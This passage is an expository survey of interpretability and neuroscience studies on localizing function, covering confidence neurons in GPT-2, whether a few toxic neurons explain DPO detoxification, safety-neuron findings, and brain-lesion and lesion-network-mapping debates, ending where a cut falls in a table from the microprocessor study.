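Neurons in the last MLP layer should be easy to interpret, because only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix come after them. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron favors, but a small group of neurons favor almost none. They raise or lower all the logits by similar amounts, and a softmax ignores any constant added to every logit.

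Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, suspected that these neurons were useful because their output vectors were so large. Training penalizes large weights, so weights that stay large probably serve a purpose. They found that the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small, which turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, maps about a dozen directions in the residual stream to nearly zero. The neurons write mostly into those directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number. The differences between logits shrink, and the model becomes less confident while its most likely token stays the same.

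A vector with two coordinates shows how this works. Suppose normalization divides the vector by its length, and the output layer reads only the first coordinate. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the reading is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.600. A neuron then adds 3.2 to the second coordinate, making the vector (3, 7.2). Its length rises to 7.8, and the reading falls to 0.385. For the last column of the table, suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the favored token's score is higher by five times the reading.

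| Case | Vector | Divisor | Reading | Probability of favored token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.600 | 95% |
| Neuron on | (3, 7.2) | 7.8 | 0.385 | 87% |
| Neuron on, divisor held fixed | (3, 7.2) | 5 | 0.600 | 95% |

The last row shows the direct effect measured with normalization held fixed. The neuron scores exactly zero, even though it lowers the most likely token's probability from 95% to 87%. An accuracy test would also miss this effect, because the most likely token stays the same.

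Stolfo and colleagues made the same comparison in GPT-2 small. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with the divisor free to vary and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in several other families of models, including Llama 2 7B. In GPT-2 small, these neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues a repeated passage, which slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but reduces it when a confident prediction is wrong.

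### The test without normalization

If confidence neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor never changes. Baroni and colleagues could test this directly with their versions of GPT-2, which have no normalization. These versions predict text almost as well as ordinary ones, though their loss on a filtered collection of text was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalization.

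The researchers identified the same three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing normalization. In the original model, replacing all three activations with their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3%. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens, so the model became more confident. The loss changed by only about 0.1%. In the version without normalization, the same replacement changed neither entropy nor loss. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization showed a weaker version of the original effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why the effect vanished.

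In the model without normalization, the three neurons still had large output vectors that pointed mostly in directions the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. A description of the neurons based on their weights would therefore be much the same for both models, although the neurons affect confidence only in the model with normalization.

In GPT-2 XL, according to Baroni and colleagues, ablating the top three confidence neurons shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the shift in smaller models, though they describe that direction inconsistently. These neurons are only part of how a model regulates its confidence. Removing normalization from GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by about 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53, whereas ablating the three neurons in the original model reduced it by little more than 3%. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control made its entropy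 match that of the version without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether confidence neurons explain why models often become more or less confident when developers train them to follow instructions. The confidence neurons were largely the same before and after this training, so the researchers concluded that these neurons don't explain the change. But overlap alone doesn't prove this, because the same neurons could be more active in one model than in the other. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons went from having a clear effect to having none.

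Normalization also distorts measurements of more ordinary components. Baroni and colleagues compared two estimates of each attention head's effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small. One held the final normalization fixed, and the other recalculated it without the head's output. The average gap between them was 49% of the average effect. In the version of the model without normalization, the gap was zero.

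Baroni and colleagues include the change in the final divisor in the "direct effect", while Stolfo and colleagues leave it out. A confidence neuron can therefore have a substantial direct effect under the first definition and almost none under the second, and a reader who sees only the number may not know which definition was used.

Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. On 480 prompts from the name task, the estimates were no more accurate in the model without normalization. The remaining errors must come from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in each attention head and the activation functions of the MLP neurons.

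## Toxicity training explained through a few neurons

Developers often train a finished language model further to make its output less offensive. This can change the model's behavior a lot while barely changing its weights, so researchers have looked for a few components that explain the difference. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues traced the effect of one training method to a small set of "toxic" MLP neurons. A later study tested this explanation on four models and found that dampening such neurons reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the effect.

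### Direct preference optimization

The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt $x$ with preferred continuation $y_+$ and rejected continuation $y_-$, training reduces the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

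Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a continuation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the preferred continuation by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the bracket is 5 and, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is about 0.47. The formula does not determine which components should change.

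Lee and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium, using pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation in each pair was the model's ordinary output. They produced the rejected one by steering the model toward toxic language.

### The case for a few toxic neurons

They trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments from the residual stream after the last layer, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe defines a direction in the residual stream, and text further along that direction is more likely to be toxic. They then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction. Many of these neurons promote insults or swear words. Subtracting the output vector of one of them from the residual stream lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

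DPO left the toxic neurons' weights almost unchanged, but their activations fell. Lee and colleagues attributed the drop to small changes in many earlier neurons, which together moved the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. The earlier neurons' output vectors moved in the opposite direction, but most of these neurons have slightly negative activations on prompts that elicit toxic text, so they subtract their output vectors from the residual stream.

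In this account, the cause is spread widely but lowers toxicity through a few neurons. The evidence for the neurons' role was weaker. Subtracting a toxic vector shows that the vector can influence the output, and the drop in activations shows that DPO affects the toxic neurons, but neither result measures how much of the improvement depends on these neurons.

### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) measured this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, co-wrote. They used the same training pairs and 1,199 prompts as the original study, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. For each model, they trained a new probe that was at least 91% accurate and selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with it.

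They then took each model as it was before DPO and set the activations of those 256 neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO works mainly by dampening toxic neurons, the patched model should be almost as inoffensive as the trained one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity score was 0.496 before DPO, 0.241 after it, and 0.488 with the patch. The share of DPO's effect that the patch reproduced is therefore

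$$\frac{0.496-0.488}{0.496-0.241}=\frac{0.008}{0.255}\approx 3\%.$$

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

(The paper's appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise its share to 18%.)

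Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if at least one of the ten tokens it promotes most is toxic. That left 59 neurons in GPT-2 Medium and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models. Patching them reproduced 20% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in the others.

The toxic neurons matter more than their number suggests. In Llama, they account for 3% of the effect but make up only about 0.06% of the MLP neurons (256 of 458,752). Still, the original account is a poor explanation of the whole effect even in the model for which Lee and colleagues developed it, and a worse one in the other models. The true shares could be somewhat higher or lower, because the patch holds each neuron at a single average regardless of the text.

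Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) had tried ablation in an earlier version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*. Setting the 100 most toxic-aligned neurons in GPT-2 Medium to zero lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.403, but setting the top 1,000 to zero lowered it only to 0.436. Many of these neurons had negative activations, so they were already subtracting a toxic vector, and ablation stopped them from doing so. Ablating only the 2,000 most toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations lowered the score to 0.319, still well above the 0.208 that DPO achieved, and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 29.1.

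### Four groups of neurons

A neuron with activation $m$ and output vector $v$ contributes

$$m\,\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

to toxicity as the probe measures it, where $w$ is the probe's direction. DPO hardly changes $v$, so nearly all of the change comes from $m$. A neuron's output vector can point toward toxicity or away from it, and its activation can be positive or negative. This gives four groups of neurons through which DPO can lower toxicity. The table uses made-up numbers, with $v\cdot w/\lVert w\rVert$ equal to 0.2 for toxic-aligned neurons and −0.2 for anti-toxic ones.

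| Group | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution to toxicity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.10 and 0.09 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative activation | −0.10 and −0.15 | −0.02 and −0.03 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | 0.50 and 0.55 | −0.10 and −0.11 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −0.15 and −0.10 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

Each neuron lowers the total by 0.01. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the first row.

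Only 52–58% of the neurons in each model shifted in a direction that lowers toxicity. The rest shifted the other way and canceled much of the benefit. In the earlier version's analysis of GPT-2 Medium, the helpful shifts added up to 48.0 on the probe's scale and the harmful ones to 40.8, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. The individual shifts are small, but there are so many neurons that a slight imbalance between the two directions can have a noticeable effect.

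The cancellation also makes percentages hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues reported in that version that dampened toxic neurons accounted for 31.8% of the reduction. This is a share of the 48.0, or about 15.3, which is more than twice the net reduction. The same neurons account for 32% of the reduction if one ignores the shifts that worked against them, or 212% if one subtracts those shifts.

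The four groups are categories for sorting neurons, not four separate mechanisms. Every neuron that lowers toxicity belongs to one of them by definition, and the members of each group shift in the right direction because the researchers selected neurons that do. In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of the selected neurons, as one would expect if alignment and sign were two independent coin tosses. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how far a neuron's activation shifted and how closely its output vector matched the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random.

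They attribute the many negative activations to functions such as GELU. That fits GPT-2 Medium, where 87% of neurons have negative average activations. In the other three models, gating alone could explain why about half of the neurons have negative activations.

### Do the groups reproduce DPO?

Yang and colleagues patched the groups into the original models one after another. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores as shares of DPO's effect.

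| Groups patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Also anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Also toxic-aligned, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Patching all four groups together comes much closer to matching DPO than patching the toxic neurons did, but the patched model has only the shifts that lowered toxicity and not those that raised it. This is probably why two of the shares exceed 100%. The patched model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences also match the real ones less closely, as measured by a score for how many tokens they share. With the four groups patched, this score fell from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama. With DPO, the scores were 0.195 and 0.221.

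As a control, the researchers patched only the neurons that had shifted the other way, and toxicity rose in all four models. This makes it less likely that patching lowers toxicity just because fixing so many neurons at their averages makes the text blander.

The control also shows that the effects of the two halves don't add up to the full effect of DPO. In Gemma, patching the helpful half lowered the score by 0.228 and patching the harmful half raised it by 0.198. Together these would lower the score by 0.030, but DPO lowered it by 0.243. The difference must come from interactions between the two halves, from parts of the model outside the MLP neurons, or from the patching method. Patching both halves at once would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's tables don't include that run.

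The groups also interact. In the earlier version's experiments on GPT-2 Medium, patching each group separately gave shares of 48%, 18%, 16% and −1%, a total of 81%, but patching them together gave 138%. Anti-toxic neurons with positive activations appeared to do nothing alone, but patching them in addition to the other three groups lowered the toxicity score from 0.193 to 0.114. In Mistral, patching the roughly 70,000 toxic-aligned neurons in the first group had about a tenth of the effect of patching the 256 most toxic-aligned ones, even though the larger set included only neurons with helpful shifts.

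Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not select neurons by how DPO had changed them. They sorted the neurons of the original models by alignment and sign, took the 55% in each category most closely aligned with the probe, and shifted their activations by 1% in the direction that should lower toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.241 in Llama, the same as with DPO, and to below DPO's score in the other three models. Text overlap fell again, to 0.196 in Llama. This is good evidence that many tiny shifts can produce an effect as large as DPO's, but weaker evidence about how DPO works, because nearly half of DPO's shifts go in the opposite direction.

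### Attention and the single direction

The corrected account still covers only MLP neurons, although DPO also adjusts the attention heads. Copying the neurons' activations from the DPO-trained model into the original model attributes to the neurons changes that may have begun in an attention head. Even if the neurons accounted for 100% of DPO's effect by this measure, that would not show that DPO works only by changing MLP weights.

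The analysis also depends on using a single direction to represent toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues tried three directions instead, associated with swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of neurons were aligned with at least one direction and against at least one other, so the researchers could no longer sort them into consistent groups. Chance would produce almost exactly this figure, since three coin tosses give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time. Most neurons probably have no particular connection with toxicity, and the label "toxic-aligned" may mean only that a neuron's output vector happens to point slightly toward the toxicity direction.

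The earlier version also assumes that the direction stays the same after DPO. Whether it does seems to depend on the concept. Du and colleagues found that the direction for truthfulness hardly differed between base models and versions trained to follow instructions, but the direction for refusing harmful requests did. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six preference-training methods in three architectures and reports that DPO often rotates or weakens the features that distinguish preferred from rejected text. If DPO also rotates the toxicity direction, a probe trained on the original model would measure some of the changes incorrectly.

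In the same comparison, other methods affected these features differently. Two made preferences easier to read with a linear probe, and two left the features largely unchanged. The thinly spread changes may therefore be typical of DPO rather than of toxicity training in general.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, REPO, that changes the model differently from DPO. REPO adds a small classifier trained to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations using the model's internal representation of each token. It then trains the language model to make the two indistinguishable to the classifier while keeping predictions on harmless text close to the original model's. In GPT-2 small, REPO made large changes concentrated in neurons that encode toxicity, whereas DPO's changes were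 small and diffuse. Toxicity on the rejected examples fell to 0.096 with REPO, compared with 0.151 with DPO. The maps of these changes come from sample prompts in one small model, so they don't show how general the difference is. Still, an explanation based on a few toxic neurons might work much better for REPO than it did for DPO.

### Rival locations for safety

Other studies have located safety behavior in particular attention heads, as *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) does, or in other small sets of neurons. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that the reported locations vary. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies often select components by different criteria and measure different behaviors.

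Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by how much their activations changed in safety training, not by what the neurons write. In three models with about 7 billion parameters each, they copied the trained activations of the 20,000 most changed neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, into a version without safety training. This recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety performance, while copying 20,000 random neurons had no effect. The top neurons promote tokens with no obvious connection to safety, such as words related to food and closing brackets. A search for toxic output vectors would have missed these neurons, which is consistent with the failure of the 256 toxic neurons to explain DPO.

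However, the study can't show whether attention heads matter less, because the researchers trained only the MLP layers. The attention heads' weights were fixed, so any explanation of the training had to begin with the MLPs.

Chaudhury (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Alignment is Localized*, after copying activations one layer at a time from the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version. On 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the middle layers had the largest effect, and a regression selected only layer 8. But a layer's activations include what every earlier component has added to the residual stream. The experiment may have found a good place to transfer the change, while the components that produced it may be spread over many earlier layers. It also covers only one pair of small models.

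Two explanations that locate a behavior in different components conflict only if each is supposed to make the other unnecessary. In the gated toy network from the first section, two researchers could each have correctly attributed 100% of the output to a different factor. Safety behavior could work similarly if attention heads carried the information that a request is harmful and MLP neurons turned it into a refusal. To find out, researchers would have to patch the heads alone, the neurons alone and then both, in the same model and on the same behavior, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. Without this comparison, an auditor can't treat either location as the whole safeguard.

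## Localization of function in the brain and in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have argued for more than 160 years about studies that assign a function to one part of a brain. According to *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*, scientists until the end of the eighteenth century thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was a single organ involved in everything. The physician Franz Joseph Gall then proposed that each part had its own function. Much of the later evidence came from people and animals with brain damage.

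### One patient and many rats

In 1839 Louis Victor Leborgne, a 30-year-old Frenchman, suddenly lost his speech and entered Bicêtre Hospital, where he spent the rest of his life. His right side later became paralyzed too. After he died in 1861, the surgeon Paul Broca examined his brain and found extensive damage in the left frontal lobe. Broca judged that the disease had started in the lower rear part of this lobe, now called Broca's area, and spread from there. Because Leborgne had at first lost only his speech, Broca concluded that speech depended on the place where the damage began.

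Broca saw the brain in 1861 and had to infer where the damage had been in 1839. He also kept the brain whole, so he could not see how deep the damage went. Researchers have since scanned it more than once, and the scans that Nina Dronkers and colleagues published in 2007 showed damage far beyond Broca's area, in the insula and a large bundle of fibers that connects the front of the brain with the back. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* revisits the case as a disconnection syndrome, in which a patient loses an ability because areas of the brain can no longer communicate. Broca's area may still contribute to speech, but Leborgne's case can't show that damage there is enough to abolish speech.

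In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley removed different amounts of tissue from different parts of rats' cortex and counted the rats' errors in mazes. The errors increased with the amount removed, and the location made little difference. Lashley called this mass action. He also proposed equipotentiality, the idea that any intact part of a region can perform the function of the whole region.

Strictly localized functions could produce the same result. Suppose a rat finds its way by sight, smell, touch and a sense of its own movements, each handled by a different quarter of the cortex. If losing any one sense adds 10 errors, and losing any two adds 20, the number of errors depends only on how much cortex is removed, even though each sense has a fixed location. Walter Hunter raised an objection of this kind in 1930. Lashley later removed the visual cortex of rats that were already blind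 and found that they still forgot the maze, so at least that region did more than process sight.

### Damage with effects elsewhere

In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term diaschisis for a loss of function in a healthy brain area that used to receive signals from a damaged one. He thought patients often improve because these distant areas gradually start working again. A test soon after an injury may therefore exaggerate what the damaged area did.

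The distant effects can begin at once. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers used a drug to silence part of the motor cortex in monkeys while recording from another area involved in grasping. Neurons in both hemispheres of that second area changed their activity as soon as the monkeys' movements deteriorated. These changes might have caused some of the deterioration, but the recordings alone can't show how much.

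In 2015, Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues compared the effects of temporarily silencing a brain area with those of permanently damaging it. Silencing the motor cortex of rats trained to press a lever in a precise rhythm disrupted the rhythm, but rats that had permanently lost this area could still produce it. In zebra finches, silencing a region that sends signals to the brain's song circuit badly disrupted the song, but birds with permanent damage to the region soon sang normally again. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* attributes the songbird result to an indirect effect on a downstream area, which later adjusted its own activity.

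For example, suppose the downstream area responds only when its total input exceeds 10. One region plays a permissive role by sending it a constant 6, which only keeps the area working and carries no information about which notes to sing. Another region plays an instructive role by sending a signal between 5 and 8 that specifies the song. Silencing the first region brings the total below 10 and stops the song, but the song returns if the downstream area then lowers its threshold to 4.

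The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told The Scientist (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*) that the work showed explicitly what one could already suspect, that a sudden manipulation can "produce effects at a distance". Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised either. He told Reardon (2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*) that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

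Recovery doesn't prove that the lost area was unimportant, because another area may have taken over. *Methods matter* describes a well-understood case in monkeys. Two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, connect separately to the circuits that move the eyes. Permanent loss of either one impairs eye movements only temporarily, but loss of both impairs them permanently. The redundant toy network in the first section behaves the same way.

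Compensation can also be immediate, as in the backup heads of GPT-2. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on mice that had learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. When researchers silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active there, previously quiet cells became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place. The behavior changed because of both the silencing and the new activity, so the change doesn't measure the contribution of the silenced cells alone.

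### What a double dissociation proves

Researchers who study brain damage often rely on double dissociations. Suppose one patient can no longer recognize faces but reads normally, and another, with damage elsewhere, reads badly but recognizes faces. The first patient alone would prove little, because recognizing faces might simply be harder than reading. Both patients together rule this out. The usual argument runs as follows:

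1. One patient fails only at faces, and the other fails only at reading.
2. If both tasks used the same processes and one task merely demanded more of them, damage could impair the harder task alone but never the easier one alone.
3. So faces must depend on some process more than reading does, and reading must depend on another more than faces do.
4. Before their injuries, both patients' brains did these tasks in the same way.
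5. The undamaged parts of each brain still work as they did before.
6. So the damaged area in the first patient normally carries out the process needed for faces, and the damaged area in the second carries out the one needed for reading.

Diaschisis and compensation are exceptions to the fifth step. Martha Farah called this step the locality assumption and criticized it in a 1994 paper, *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. If areas continually influence one another, damage to one changes what the others do, so a patient's remaining abilities are not simply the normal ones minus a part.

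One of Farah's examples was a small artificial neural network that she and James McClelland had built to study patients who lose knowledge of either living or nonliving things. Such patients seem to show that the brain stores the two kinds of knowledge separately. The network instead had one group of units for what things look like and another for what they are used for. On average, a living thing activated 16.1 visual units and 2.1 functional units, while a nonliving thing activated 9.4 visual units and 6.7 functional units. Damage to the visual units mostly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mostly impaired knowledge of nonliving things. The network therefore showed a double dissociation between living and nonliving things, although it had no separate part for either.

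Damage to the visual units also made the network worse at recalling what living things do, even though the functional units were intact. Each living thing had too few functional units for them to work without support from the visual ones. A researcher who accepted the locality assumption would have looked for damage to functional knowledge of living things and found none.

If many brain areas interact only weakly, the assumption may often be a good approximation, but it is hard to know when. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested several methods on models in which the researchers had decided which areas mattered. In some models a single area contributed, and in others two areas supported, duplicated or inhibited each other. Methods that analyzed one area at a time identified several areas as contributing even when only one did, and correcting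 for the size of the damage didn't solve the problem. Methods that analyzed all areas jointly did considerably better.

### Motion and faces

A well-known claim about human vision is that an area called MT is essential for perceiving motion. The evidence came partly from a patient who could barely see movement after damage to both sides of the brain. In their *Reply* to two critics, Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025) report results from 307 stroke patients. Nine had damage to MT, but only four of them had trouble perceiving motion. Of the 25 patients with motion deficits, 84% had no damage to MT. The researchers conclude that MT isn't critical for perceiving motion and that the brain processes features like motion in distributed networks.

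Griffis and Boes had objected that weak statistical results are not evidence against specialized areas, and suggested testing MT directly instead of searching the whole brain. Lugtmeijer and colleagues answer that the same whole-brain search easily found the link between the primary visual cortex and blind regions of the visual field, so it should also have found other areas that are critical in the same way. The strongest association with motion deficits was near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, not in MT.

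The patient data still suggest that MT contributes to motion perception. If all 307 patients took the motion test, 44% of those with damage to MT had a deficit (4 of 9), compared with 7% of the others (21 of 298). Nine patients are too few to measure the rate precisely, but a sixfold difference would be surprising if MT played no part in motion perception. A stroke also usually damages only one side of the brain, which leaves the MT on the other side intact. The results are strong evidence that damage to MT doesn't reliably abolish motion perception, but much weaker evidence that MT doesn't normally help with it.

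Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023) note in *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions* that knowledge of how strokes affect higher vision came mainly from single patients whom researchers had chosen for their symptoms. Case studies that choose patients this way would tend to miss the five patients who had damage to MT but saw motion normally.

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used brain imaging to find a patch on the underside of the brain that responded more to faces than to common objects in 12 of 15 people. They also compared faces with houses, scrambled faces and hands to rule out simpler explanations, and named the patch the fusiform face area.

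James Haxby and colleagues challenged the idea of a separate face area in 2001. They recorded activity across a wide region of visual cortex while six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, shoes and other categories. About 96% of the time, they could tell from the pattern of activity which of two categories a person was viewing. When they left out the places that responded most strongly to those categories, accuracy fell only to about 94%. Information about faces was therefore available well outside the face area.

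Haxby and colleagues' method works like a probe on a language model, so it can find information in the brain but can't show that the brain uses it. Kanwisher and colleagues' result has the same weakness, since an area could respond to faces without helping anyone see them. *Causal mapping of human brain function* (Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues, 2022) arranges methods of studying the human brain along a continuum by the strength of their causal evidence. Stimulating an area, for example, gives stronger evidence than imaging it.

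In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a small current through electrodes over the face-selective areas of a patient awaiting epilepsy treatment. The patient said the doctor's face turned into somebody else's, while other objects changed little. In a 2017 study by Gerwin Schalk and colleagues, stimulation made another patient see parts of a face on objects such as a ball. So activity in these areas can change what a person sees, and the change largely concerns faces. In monkeys, though, stimulating one face area also activates others and can alter how the animals perceive some objects other than faces. The experiments support a specialized role for these areas but don't show that any of them works alone.

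### Recording from 279 areas at once

Most studies of animals record from one or a few brain areas, usually those where the researchers expect to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, avoided this by having 12 laboratories run the same experiment. *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity* describes the task, in which a pattern appears on the left or right of a screen and a mouse turns a wheel to move it to the center. The mouse gets water for a correct turn and hears a noise after an error. The pattern appears more often on one side for a while, so expecting it on that side also helps the mouse.

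*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Signals about the pattern the mouse saw appeared briefly in areas long associated with vision. They then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up gradually and also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

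A study of almost any single area could therefore have correctly reported neurons that predict the mouse's movement, but this would do little to distinguish the area, because nearly every other area has such neurons too. The recordings don't show that movement depends on all these areas. Many of them may receive signals about a decision made elsewhere, just as a transformer's later layers can all read an earlier layer's output. Early visual signals were more localized, so how widespread a function appears depends partly on which signal researchers look for and when.

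### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Damage to different parts of the brain sometimes causes the same symptom. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries to explain this by finding a network that all the damaged places belong to. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, for example, starts from 61 lesions in people who became aggressive after a brain injury. There were no scans of the patients from before their injuries, so the researchers used scans of 1,000 healthy young adults to map which other areas were normally active at the same time as each damaged place. They then looked for areas that many of the 61 maps had in common.

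Researchers have published more than 200 studies involving this method, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it to choose where to stimulate patients' brains. In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that it gives nearly the same answer for almost any condition. They reduced its main steps to one formula. The score of area $r$ is

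$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|m_s|}\sum_{i\in m_s}C_{ir},$$

where $m_s$ is the set of areas damaged in patient $s$, $|m_s|$ is their number, and $C_{ir}$ is the average correlation between the activity of areas $i$ and $r$ in healthy people. The patients determine only which rows of the table $C$ the method adds up. With enough scattered lesions, it adds up something close to the whole table, and the highest scores go to areas that are well connected to everything.

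Suppose a brain has areas A, B and C, and a hub. The hub has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the three areas, and they have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. One condition results from damage to A or B, and another from damage to B or C. If we leave out each area's correlation with itself, the hub's average correlation with the damaged areas is 0.6 in both conditions, and no other area's average exceeds 0.1. A study of either condition would report that the hub is central to it.

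Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analyzed 102 published networks for conditions as different as migraine, addiction and stuttering. Of these, 78 significantly resembled the map of how well connected each area is in healthy people. In several cases, moving the lesions to random places produced a map that correlated with the original at 0.73 to 0.95. Nine basic properties of the healthy connections explained, on average, 93% of the variation in the maps with available lesion data.

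The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks, because maps can combine the same nine ingredients differently. The average correlation between the published networks was also only 0.40, so real differences between them are possible. The comparison with random lesions is more damaging, because 70 of the 78 maps that van den Heuvel and colleagues could test this way did not differ significantly from maps made from random lesions, even by a lenient standard.

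Shan Siddiqi and Fox, both at Harvard, responded with a reanalysis in February. In *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), Siddiqi says they had long known about the overlap and dealt with it by testing specificity, comparing the lesions behind one condition with lesions behind others. Van den Heuvel doubts that this can fix a method that draws every network from the same table. Fox concedes that the method's developers never published clear instructions, so a reader could easily miss the importance of the specificity test. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Boes also calls the convergence a known problem and recommends checking whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. A 2020 study found that the method did not successfully predict stroke patients' deficits.

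Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tried to separate real networks from the effect of hubs. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only areas that scored higher with the real lesions than the moved lesions. Some areas met this criterion for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, but none did for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or for artificial lesions.

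So the method can detect something when researchers compare its results with a suitable baseline, although many published networks may not differ from that baseline. The migraine result is inconclusive because the data covered only 11 places. The visual result is reassuring but not very informative, since many lesions that impair vision already lie in or near the visual areas. Claims about language models based on successful edits needed the same kind of baseline.

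### A microprocessor with a known design

Nobody knows the right answer in any of these disputes, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could record and alter every transistor, which no one can do with the neurons of a human brain.

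"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors". Its lesion test forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether each game still drew its first image.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
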